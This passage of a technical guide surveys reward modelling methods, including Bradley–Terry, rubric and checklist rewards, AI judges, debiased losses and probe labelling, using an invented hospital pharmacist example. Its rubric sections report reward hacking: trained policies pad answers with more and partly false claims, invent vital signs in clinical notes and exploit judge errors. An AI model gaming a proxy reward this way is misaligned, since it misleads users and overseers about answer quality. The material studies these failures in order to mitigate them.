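*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that proposes one answer at a time and gets a comment on it, but never observes the reward. A hypothesis $\eta$ determines the reward $r_\eta(a)$ of every answer $a$ and the comments that the answer would get. The learner has a verifier, a loss that is zero when a comment is consistent with a hypothesis and positive otherwise. The theory assumes that the learner can work out the rewards under each hypothesis, and that the true hypothesis has the lowest expected verifier loss.

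The paper measures a problem's difficulty by its transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of answers in which each can still be a surprise. An answer can be a surprise if two hypotheses fit the comments on all earlier answers about equally well but predict clearly different rewards for this one. The ordinary eluder dimension is the corresponding number for a learner that observes rewards. Xu and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, learning from comments is no harder than learning from rewards by this measure.

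One sufficient condition follows directly from the definitions. Suppose $\eta'$ is true, and let $e_{\eta,\eta'}(a)$ be the expected verifier loss of $\eta$ on answer $a$, minus the lowest expected loss of any hypothesis. Comments are at least as informative as rewards if

$$e_{\eta,\eta'}(a)\ge\big(r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)\big)^2$$

for every answer and every pair of hypotheses. Whenever two hypotheses disagree about the quality of an answer, the comment must then help to rule out the false one. "The tone is pleasant" fails this test for a medication answer, because the comment would be the same whether the dose was right or wrong.

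The paper's main example is a chain of $L$ reasoning steps, each chosen from $|S|$ options. The reward is 1 only if every step is correct. Leaving out constant factors, with ten options for each of five steps the dimensions are:

| Feedback | Dimension | With $\lvert S\rvert=10$, $L=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 50 |
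| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| All the correct steps | constant | 1 |

If the learner knows which step is wrong, it can try the options for that step before moving on to the next. With only the reward, it has to get every step right at once. The example is unusually favourable to comments because an all-or-nothing reward carries so little information, and a rating or a preference between two partly correct answers would carry more. The theory also concerns a learner that chooses each answer it asks about, not a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons. Still, a pharmacist who rejects an answer has usually already found a wrong statement in it, and marking that statement takes only a moment.

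### Choosing a loss for the same labels

Regression on ratings minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating of each answer. Its scores mean the same thing across prompts. Wang and colleagues point out that a score of 3 from a regression model means "mostly helpful", so developers can discard every answer below a fixed threshold. They can't do this with the rewards from Wang and colleagues' best Bradley–Terry model, which ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench. But regression also penalises errors that raise or lower the scores of both answers to a prompt by the same amount, whereas Bradley–Terry training does not.

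Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a learned reward doesn't even need the correct gaps between answers. Their criterion is order consistency, which means the learned reward must rank answers in the same order as the true reward. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward meets this criterion. The paper is the conference version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*.

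Sun and colleagues use it to justify a simple alternative to Bradley–Terry. They split every pair, label the chosen answer "won" and the rejected one "lost", and train an ordinary classifier on the individual answers. The classifier's log-odds of "won" serve as the reward. Developers can use almost any classification method, including decision trees on features from a frozen language model.

Best-of-n, where developers draw several answers and keep the one with the highest reward, depends only on the order of the rewards, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the differences between them. Suppose the true rewards are 0 for a wrong dose, 4 for the right dose, and 5 and 5.5 for a plain and a friendly answer to another question. An increasing transformation could turn these into 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 without changing which answers best-of-n picks. But with $\beta=1$ and a reference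 policy that gives both doses equally often, the trained policy would give the right dose 62% of the time instead of 98%.

The study compared the methods in over 12,000 runs, with six language models, two datasets and several levels of label noise. It measured success by the quality of the answer that the learned reward ranked first among 500 samples. Classification did better overall and its results fell less as label errors increased, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Classification's overall advantage is somewhat surprising, because the simulated labellers followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

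Having careful specialists isn't enough reason for a group to use Bradley–Terry, because the error rate includes close calls. If the better answer wins 80% of the time on a typical pair, 20% of the labels count as errors, however careful the pharmacist is. The smallest training set in the study also had 5,000 comparisons, more than ten times as many as the hospital group has.

The study also found that comparing answers to different prompts worked better than comparing answers to the same prompt, especially when the answers to one prompt were very similar. All the labels came from existing reward models rather than people, and this matters most for that result. A reward model can compare any two answers by their scores, but a pharmacist might find it much harder to say whether a good answer about storing insulin is better than a fair one about warfarin.

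Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* that accuracy can hide large differences between training methods. They trained 60 small reward models on about 100,000 pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss and four modified versions of it. They combined each loss with ordinary labels and with three sets of soft targets. One set kept each pair's own target, one shuffled the targets among pairs from the same source, and one gave every pair from a source the same average target.

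Every soft-target model was within one percentage point of the accuracy of the corresponding model with ordinary labels, even when the targets were shuffled so that they belonged to the wrong pairs. With the plain Bradley–Terry loss, models with the correct targets kept 90% of the original average reward gap, and those with shuffled targets kept 82%. Shuffled targets also gave smaller gaps than correct targets with the other four losses. In policy training, shrinking every gap to 82% would have the same effect as raising $\beta$ by about a fifth.

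The models also differed in how much superficial edits, such as added padding or a more agreeable tone, changed their scores. With the plain Bradley–Terry loss, giving every pair the same target reduced this effect more than giving each pair its own. The opposite was true with NormBT, a version of the loss that adjusts each pair's influence by how different the network's representations of the two answers are. A target that works well with one loss may therefore work less well with another.

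Lin and colleagues didn't train a policy, and they calculated their targets from features of the answers, with no human judgments of strength. All the targets were between 90.5% and 99.5%. Human strength labels vary much more, so they may affect accuracy more. To find out, the hospital group can use the shuffling test, training one model with the pharmacists' strength labels and another with the same labels shuffled among the pairs, then comparing accuracy and reward gaps on held-out pairs. If the two models do equally well, the group has no evidence that the strength labels helped, even if both beat a model trained on choices alone.

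## Scoring the components of quality instead of the whole

Ratings, strengths of preference and rankings all record a judgment of the whole answer. The hospital group can also break that judgment into parts that are easier to check, such as whether the dose is correct. A program or an AI judge can score these parts on as many answers as the group likes. The group then needs the pharmacists' comparisons only to learn how much each part matters.

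### Fitting five weights

Suppose the group chooses five yes-or-no components. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the score $s_k(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer has component $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted sum $r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y)$, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{5}w_k\,\big[s_k(x,A)-s_k(x,B)\big]\Big).$$

This is a logistic regression with five inputs, the differences between the two answers' scores. An invented fit to the 400 training comparisons might look like this, with A and B as the two answers to the warfarin patient:

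| Component | A | B | Pairs that differ | Weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States no wrong dose | 1 | 1 | 60 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Warns of any interaction | 1 | 0 | 40 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Answers the question | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Says what to do next | 1 | 0 | 200 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Uses plain, friendly language | 0 | 1 | 160 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The reward gap is $2.5+0.8-0.5=2.8$, so the model predicts that a pharmacist picks A 94% of the time.

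A standard large-sample result is that fitting $d$ weights to $n$ comparisons gives an expected loss on new pairs about $d/(2n)$ above the lowest loss that any weights could reach. For five weights and 400 comparisons, the increase is about 0.006. An output layer on a frozen language model might have 4,096 weights, and by the same formula it would need about 330,000 comparisons to keep the increase that small. Regularisation reduces that number a great deal, but five weights are still far easier to estimate.

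Some components benefit less than others. A pair helps estimate a component's weight only if its two answers differ on that component, and only 40 pairs differ on the interaction warning. In most of those, one answer is strongly favored overall, so the preference reveals little, and the true weight could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.7. The formula also assumes that the group chose its components in advance. If the group tries thirty components on the same 400 comparisons and keeps the five that fit best, the real error will be larger than the formula gives.

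### What the weighted sum assumes

The weighted sum assumes that good components can make up for a bad one. An answer that gets only the dose wrong scores 5.3, while one that gets only the dose and the warning right scores 5.5. The model gives the second answer just a 55% chance of being preferred, whereas a pharmacist would probably never accept the wrong dose.

More labels won't fix this, but a different formula might. The group could give credit for the other four components only when the dose is right, which still needs only five weights. Or it could drop the formula and estimate a separate reward for each of the 32 possible combinations of scores. That requires estimating 31 numbers, because only the differences between rewards matter, and raises the expected loss by about 0.04. But some combinations will hardly occur in 400 pairs, and with twenty components there would be about a million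 combinations.

The other assumption is that the pharmacists' preference depends only on the components. This is the same as the adapter's condition in the earlier theory, except that five scores replace the learned features.

### A quality that no component measures

Suppose two answers to the warfarin question get the same five scores, but one also tells the patient to skip tonight's warfarin, and pharmacists prefer the other 98% of the time. Any reward computed only from the five scores is the same for both answers, so the model predicts that pharmacists will choose each one half the time. Its loss on this pair is 0.69, while the lowest possible loss is 0.10. Scoring another 60,000 answers on the same components or collecting more comparisons from the pharmacists would not reduce that loss.

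Write the target reward as $\sum_k w_k s_k+v\,q$, where $q$ is the omitted quality and $v$ its weight. Then split $q$ into two parts:

$$q=\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]+\big(q-\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]\big).$$

The component scores can predict some of the quality they don't measure directly, and the fitted weights include that part, but the prediction holds only for answers like those in the training data. The scores contain no information about the rest. Suppose the pharmacists subtract 2 points for a false statement, which no component measures, and add 0.8 for telling the patient what to do next. If answers with next steps contain a false statement 10 percentage points more often than answers without, the fitted weight for next steps will be roughly $0.8-0.2=0.6$. A policy trained on this reward will add next steps everywhere, some of them invented. If the difference in false statements grows to 50 percentage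 points, including next steps will change the pharmacists' rating by $0.8-1.0=-0.2$ on average, but the reward will still add 0.6.

The group can look for omitted qualities by showing two pharmacists the same 40 pairs, with both items in each pair scoring identically on every component. If the components were complete, the pharmacists would choose at random and agree on about 20 pairs. If they agree on 34, the components omit something, which the pharmacists will probably identify if they write down a reason for each choice.

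### Rewards built from length and relevance

Before rubrics became a common training reward, Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tried to rebuild a reward model from features that anyone can interpret. They multiplied an answer's length (its word count divided by 100) by the share of its three-word sequences that were unique and by its relevance, measured as the similarity between the embeddings of question and answer. For questions with one correct answer, they replaced length and relevance with similarity to a reference answer.

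Multiplying the components worked better than adding them in their trials. Length times the unique share is roughly the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by 100, so repeating a paragraph doesn't increase it. New but irrelevant text still increases it, so the product also has to include relevance.

Kim and Seo trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version for up to 5,000 steps. Every 500 steps they compared the feature reward with the score from a strong reward model, which stood in for the truth. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two always rose together:

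| Feature reward | Rank correlation with the stand-in |
|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 |
| Length × unique share | 0.05 |
| Length × unique share × relevance | 0.86 |
| Final version, split by type of question | 0.99 |

With length alone, the stand-in's score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell. Training with the final version also raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.9% to 23.4%, compared with 28.0% when training with UltraRM-13B, a reward model trained on AI and human preferences.

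Kim and Seo chose the features by trial and error and fitted no weights on human labels. They used a reward model trained on AI feedback as the ground truth, so the experiment shows how to raise that model's scores, including by exploiting any bias it has toward long answers.

### Rubrics and checklists as rewards

Later work replaced the fixed features with a list of requirements written for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 7 to 20 requirements per prompt from a reference answer. An AI judge checked the model's response against each requirement, and the reward was the weighted share that the response met, $\sum_k w_k s_k/\sum_k w_k$. The weights, set by hand, were 1.0 for essential requirements, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a named pitfall.

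One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because rapid correction is dangerous. On a plain reading of the rubric, adding up the points gives 1.7 out of 5.3 to an answer that applies the formula to the patient's data and recommends all 780, and only slightly more, 1.9, to an answer that states only the safe dose.

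Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating, which worked better overall than the weighted sum. They tested this version on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, after training a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 others:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
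| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The rubric written without a reference answer scored 8.1 points higher than the judge's plain rating, and writing it from a reference answer added another 3.9 points. The evidence for careful weighting is weak. In a separate set of runs, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, though a difference that small may be noise. Gunjal and colleagues leave learned weights to future work, so their results don't show what fitting weights on target labels would add.

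*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares this kind of reward directly with reward models trained on preferences. A language model wrote checklists for 130,000 user instructions after looking at answers of varying quality and listing how they could fail. An AI judge scored each item 25 times, and small programs checked items such as required keywords. The weighted scores then decided which of two answers to prefer in direct preference training. The main competitor was Skywork, a leading preference reward model, which labelled pairs for the same 7-billion-parameter policy:

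| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork labels | Checklist labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 37.1 |

Checklists did best on the two benchmarks that score answers against lists of requirements. Skywork was slightly better on one of the two benchmarks that compare whole answers and clearly better on the other.

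The comparison also doesn't hold labelling effort equal. Skywork was an existing general-purpose model. The checklists needed no human labels, but the judging took about four days on eight GPUs. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics only with AI judges' ratings and with imitation of expert answers. For the hospital group, a fair test would give both methods the same number of pharmacist hours. If a comparison takes five minutes, 400 of them take about 33 hours. In that time, the pharmacists could write rubrics for about 130 questions at 15 minutes each. The group could then test both rewards on the 200 held-out comparisons.

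### Optimising what the rubric lists

The main objection to rubrics is that a policy will improve whatever they list at the expense of everything else. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found strong evidence of this in medicine. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model using rubrics and an accurate AI judge, then had three stronger judges compare its answers with those of the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it.

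On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics explain much of this pattern, because items that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that require a statement to be true or something to be absent carried only 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained model's answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

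Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and they ran each configuration only once. Their judges were also language models, which may share blind spots. Still, the result weakens the case from HealthBench scores, because 76.1% of that benchmark's weight also rewards the presence of content, so a policy that pads its answers could score well. A policy can also learn to exploit errors in how the AI judge scores rubric items. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases in the judge. But even a judge that scored every item correctly would miss whatever the rubric leaves out.

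### Revising the rubric on strong answers

A rubric that separates bad answers from decent ones may give every good answer full marks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the best answers do the most damage. They assume that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the starting policy, and that the proxy rearranges these values by a function $f$. After training with a KL penalty, the expected true quality is

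$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,\omega(u)\,du,\qquad \omega(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt},$$

where $g(u)$ is the true quality of the answers with proxy reward $u$. The weight $\omega(u)$ on an error therefore grows exponentially with the proxy reward. At $\beta=0.1$, reversing the order of the best tenth of answers lowers expected quality by about 0.010. Reversing the order of the worse half lowers it by only 0.002.

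The method starts with a rubric that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone. It uses the rubric to score a pool of answers from strong models, asks GPT-4.1 what distinguishes the top two, adds that difference to the rubric, and repeats the process. On medical prompts, the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model was 21.7% with the initial rubrics and 34.4% after four rounds of refinement with varied strong answers. The decline from overoptimisation also came later. However, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so the gain may partly reflect its preferences.

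This revision helps with omissions only if they show up as differences between strong answers. In the theory, proxy reward is a function $f$ of true quality, so equally good answers must get the same proxy reward, which rules out omitted qualities. Revision could also make the imbalance worse. The most common change to the medical rubrics, at 16.7%, was to require another explicit statement or justification, while only 6.6% of changes added penalties.

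Zhang and colleagues also report that adding 5,000 answers from other models to 5,000 from the current policy did not help a Bradley–Terry reward model guide training. They argue that rubrics need less data because each item states a general principle. That suits the hospital group, but only if someone knows the principle.

*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some rubric items during training so that the policy can't optimize for a fixed list, but it can't add criteria that were missing from the original rubric.

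### Adding penalties

Penalties address the imbalance. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning steps. The checklist project added its own penalty after early models learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer. Every checklist then included a full-weight requirement to address the request directly, without irrelevant material.

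But a penalty has to describe a mistake the policy makes. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing all the pitfall items left the score at 37.2%, and they suggest that language models are poor at anticipating which mistakes a policy will make. The hospital group could ask its pharmacists to list the mistakes they see, and check every dose in an answer against a drug database, including doses the patient didn't ask about.

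### Learning a remainder from target labels

The group can also keep the weighted sum and add a learned term for whatever it misses:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y)+u^\top h(x,y),$$

where $h$ contains features from a frozen language model, and $u$ contains weights that the group fits on the pharmacists' comparisons with a penalty on large values. Unlike the component scores, these features may register that an answer tells the patient to skip warfarin.

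Fitting the remainder uses some of the labels that the components saved. Without the penalty, twenty extra weights raise the expected loss by about $20/800=0.025$. Suppose the omitted quality decides 5% of pairs and the features capture it perfectly. The loss on those pairs falls from 0.69 to 0.10, which lowers the average loss over all pairs by 0.03, only slightly more than the extra weights add. If the quality decides only 2% of pairs, the reduction is 0.012, so the average loss rises overall. Adding the missing quality as a sixth component would raise the expected loss by only about 0.001, much less than learning it through the remainder.

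Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study the simplest remainder, which replaces the surrogate's score with the target label on every labelled answer and changes nothing else. This works when only a few distinct answers are possible. For clinical notes, they used a less demanding method and had a language model rewrite the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. The original rubric rewarded documented vital signs, so notes with invented ones scored well.

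The eight notes helped only if they exposed this fault. When the notes came from the untrained model, which rarely invents vital signs, the share of notes with three or more invented signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. When the researchers chose notes more like those a policy trained on the original judge would write, the share fell to 1.0%. In both cases another language model labeled the notes, and physicians might have found different faults.

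## Using AI judges and correcting them with target labels

The hospital group can also keep its original question, which of two answers is better, and have a language model answer it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists reward modelling and filtering synthetic data among the uses of such judgments. Their main advantage is their low price. *JudgeLM* (2023) puts the cost of 100,000 GPT-4 judgments at about 4,000 dollars. At that rate, the group's 60,000 comparisons would cost about 2,400 dollars, whereas pharmacists would need 5,000 hours at five minutes per pair.

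### How a judge labels a pair

A judge can score one answer at a time instead of comparing two, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that such scores may miss subtle differences between answers and may shift when developers change the judge model. If a judge compares two answers and gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, developers can use that probability as a soft target instead of recording only the choice. When they can't read the probability, they can run the same comparison several times and count how often A wins.

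Judges make systematic errors, and the easiest to measure is a preference for whichever answer comes first. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add one term to the Bradley–Terry model for it:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{judge picks A})}{P(\text{judge picks B})}=s_A-s_B+a\,b.$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the judge's underlying scores, $a$ is 1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second, and $b$ is the strength of the position effect. If $s_A$ is 1 higher than $s_B$ and $b$ is also 1, the judge picks A 88% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. Averaging the two log-odds gives 1, the correct gap. Averaging the two probabilities gives 69% instead of the correct 73%, so developers should average the log-odds. Judging each pair only once, in random order, turns the position effect into noise, which does less harm than always showing the new policy's answer first.

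Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove a judge's preference for long answers or for answers from its own model family. The preference for a model family can also spread to judges trained on that judge's output. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge on judgments by either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. They then tested both versions on pairs in which the worse answer came from GPT-4, which had been prompted to include flaws. The judge trained on GPT-3.5's judgments picked the better answer in 26.9% of these pairs, compared with 18.2% for the judge trained on GPT-4's, although the latter was slightly more accurate on ordinary pairs. When the GPT-4-trained judge learned only from examples on which both teachers had picked the same answer, it still chose correctly in only 18.0% of the pairs,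 so GPT-4's written feedback must have carried the bias as well.

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most developers either treat a judge's output as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as averaging over several prompts. Averaging won't help if, for example, the judge overlooks drug interactions with every prompt.

### Spreading a few labels through a model's activations

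The group could also train its own cheap labeller on the pharmacists' choices. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) use a linear probe, which is a logistic regression on a model's activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it reads a text). They train the probe on 500 labelled pairs to distinguish chosen from rejected answers, using activations at the last token of each answer from layers near the middle of the network. The probe then labels 50,000 further pairs, with the higher-scoring answer in each marked as preferred, and ordinary preference training follows.

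On HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, the probes matched the human choice in 57–62% of pairs, close to the 63% agreement between annotators. When prompted to judge the pairs themselves, the models matched it in 47–51%. But on another dataset, Nectar, the largest model was right 90% of the time when prompted, while the probes reached only about 75%, so a probe isn't always the better labeller.

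Galatolo and Beloucif next compared policies trained on the probe's labels with policies trained directly on original labels, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues. The probe always had 500 labels. The table gives its share of wins minus its share of losses, in percentage points, with an AI judge comparing answers to 500 test prompts:

| Model | Against 500 original labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
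|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | +18 | +6 | −21 | −21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | −6 | −26 | −39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11 | +6 | −18 | −36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3 | +6 | −13 | −32 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −3 | +2 | −32 | −47 |

With 500 test prompts, differences of up to about seven points could be noise, so the probe clearly helped only two of the five models at equal budgets. With the probe, all five were well behind the direct method once it had 2,500 labels. The 50,000 new labels add no judgments to the original 500. They extend what the probe learned from those 500, and its mistakes, to many more pairs.

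Probe labels looked better with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a training method that tolerates noisy labels better. Some IPO policies trained on probe labels beat policies trained on all 50,000 original labels. But on Nectar, all five IPO policies trained on probe labels lost more than half their comparisons with policies trained on random labels, so the IPO results are weak evidence that the probe's labels were good.

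### The debiased loss

Whether the cheap labels come from a judge or a probe, the group can use its target labels to correct the training loss. Let $\Delta$ be the reward model's gap between answers A and B, and let $z$ be 1 if the pharmacist picks A and 0 otherwise. The Bradley–Terry loss is then

$$\ell(\Delta,z)=\log(1+e^{\Delta})-z\Delta.$$

The judge's label $\hat z$ gives a loss of the same form. The group first computes the average loss over all $N$ pairs with the judge's labels. On the $n$ double-labelled pairs, it then computes how much the loss changes when the pharmacists' labels replace the judge's, and adds the average change:

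$$L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\Delta_i,\hat z_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\Delta_j,z_j)-\ell(\Delta_j,\hat z_j)\big].$$

Suppose a candidate reward model has an average loss of 0.50 on the judge's labels. On the 400 double-labelled pairs, its loss is 0.52 with the judge's labels and 0.61 with the pharmacists'. The correction is the difference, 0.09, so the debiased loss is 0.59. Training has to recompute the correction as the reward model changes, because the model may come to fit different errors by the judge.

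If the group draws the double-labelled pairs at random, the expected value of the first average is the loss on the judge's labels over all pairs, and the expected value of the second is the loss on the pharmacists' labels minus the loss on the judge's. The expected value of their sum is therefore the loss on the pharmacists' labels, however inaccurate the judge is.

The group can also select pairs with unequal probabilities, as long as it knows them. It divides each pair's correction by the probability of double-labelling that pair, then averages over all $N$ pairs. A pair with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times if the group draws it and zero times otherwise, so it counts once on average. Later sections discuss which pairs should have a higher chance.

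The correction fails if pharmacists skip the pairs they find hard. Suppose half the pairs are hard, and the judge's bias is 20 points on these and zero on the rest. If the pharmacists label 90% of the easy pairs but only 30% of the hard ones, three-quarters of their labels are for easy pairs, and the estimated bias is 5 points instead of 10. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for estimates of a system's average rating. It combines a model that predicts human ratings with weights based on the chance that a rater completes a rating, and its estimate is valid if either the model or the weights are good enough. But both depend on recorded features of the raters and the texts, so neither can correct for the missing labels if no recorded feature shows which pairs are hard.

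A probe may fit its training pairs perfectly. Its labels would then match the pharmacists' on all 400 pairs, and the correction would be zero even if the probe were wrong about most new pairs. To prevent this, the group can train five probes, each on 320 pairs, and use each to label only the 80 left out of its training.

### Why a large network can exploit the correction

The term $\log(1+e^\Delta)$ cancels in the correction, which leaves $(\hat z_j-z_j)\Delta_j$ for each double-labelled pair. This is zero whenever the pharmacist and the judge agree. In the invented pilot they disagreed on 88 of the 400 pairs, so only those 88 contribute to the correction.

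Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, a method for training image generators, show that the debiased loss is the same as ordinary training with altered labels. Each double-labelled pair gets the label

$$\hat z+\frac{N}{n}(z-\hat z).$$

In the paper's experiments, $N/n$ was 4. The hospital group has 60,400 pairs in all, so its ratio is 151. When the judge picks B and the pharmacist picks A, the new label is 151, whereas an ordinary label never exceeds 1. The loss on that pair is then $\log(1+e^{\Delta})-151\Delta$, which falls without limit as $\Delta$ grows.

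A network large enough to memorise single pairs could therefore drive the debiased loss towards minus infinity by giving 88 pairs enormous reward gaps, without learning anything about the other questions. The debiased loss is unbiased for any fixed reward model, but that guarantee doesn't cover a model the group selects from millions by minimising the loss. It is safer to use the loss with a small adapter or the five component weights from the previous section, because neither can fit each pair separately. A larger network would need a strong penalty on large gaps, and the group should stop training when the loss begins to rise on target labels left out of the correction.

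### How many target labels a corrected judge is worth

For a single average, such as how often pharmacists pick the more cautious answer, it is possible to work out exactly how much the judge helps. Let $\bar z_n$ be the pharmacists' average on the double-labelled pairs, and $\hat z_n$ and $\hat z_N$ the judge's averages on those pairs and on all pairs. The corrected estimate is

$$\bar z_n+c\,(\hat z_N-\hat z_n).$$

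The bracket has an expected value of zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight $c$. The debiased loss above corresponds to $c=1$. If $N$ is much larger than $n$, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2-2c\rho\sigma\tau+c^2\tau^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are the standard deviations of the pharmacists' and the judge's labels and $\rho$ is their correlation. Setting the derivative to zero gives $c=\rho\sigma/\tau$ and a variance of $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)/n$. Pharmacists' labels alone would need a sample of

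$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

to be equally accurate. With $n=400$ and $\rho=0.7$ this is about 784. The gain falls quickly as the correlation drops, to 533 at $\rho=0.5$ and 440 at $\rho=0.3$.

Using $c=1$ can be worse than having no judge. If both labels have the same variance, the variance of the estimate is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$, which exceeds $\sigma^2/n$ when $\rho$ is below 0.5. A judge that tosses a coin would halve the value of the pharmacists' labels. The disagreements in the pilot give these figures for the hospital's judge:

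| Type of question | Pharmacist labels | Correlation | Worth with $c=1$ | Worth with the best $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 100 | 0.31 | 43 | 111 |
| Dosing | 200 | 0.58 | 240 | 302 |
| Routine questions | 100 | 0.53 | 98 | 140 |
| All | 400 | 0.54 | 436 | 566 |

On interactions, the unweighted correction would throw away more than half the value of the pharmacists' work. The debiased loss can use a weight as well:

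$$L_c=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell(\Delta_j,z_j)+c\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\Delta_i,\hat z_i)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell(\Delta_j,\hat z_j)\right].$$

With $c=0$, this is ordinary training on the pharmacists' labels. The group can choose $c$ by cross-validation on those labels, but with so few labels it can probably only distinguish a weight near 0 from a weight near 1.

### Experiments with debiased preference training

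*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to policies. Its first method, debiased direct preference optimisation (DDPO), is the debiased loss with $c=1$ and the DPO loss as $\ell$. The human-labelled answers can come from a different policy than the AI-labelled ones, because DDPO weights each human-labelled pair by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. These ratios can be extreme for long texts. If every token of two 200-token answers is 2% more likely under one policy, the weight is about 2,750.

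Their bound on DDPO's loss of reward has three terms. One shrinks as AI labels accumulate, and another comes from errors in the probability ratios. The third, for the human labels, is proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the AI and human labels disagree, so correcting a judge that rarely disagrees with people takes few human labels. Since this is an upper bound with unstated constants, it doesn't show at what disagreement rate a judge begins to help. For evenly split labels and $c=1$, the variance formula gives a rate of 25%.

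The second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. It uses the judge to estimate how often people would prefer the new policy's answers to the reference policy's, subtracts the bias measured on human-labelled pairs, and adjusts the policy to raise the corrected estimate. Xia and colleagues prove that with far more AI labels than human ones, this estimate reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can have in large samples. The proof assumes that the judge's preference probabilities converge to the human ones. If the judge permanently overlooks drug interactions, for example, the correction can still remove its bias, but the efficiency result no longer applies.

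In most of the experiments, Xia and colleagues simulated the judge by flipping 40% of the true labels at random, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. They compared DDPO with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and with DPO on all the true labels. These are the win rates at the lowest sampling temperature tested. For film reviews the opponent was the same model before preference training, and for the other tasks it was a set of reference answers:

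| Task | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | DPO, all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
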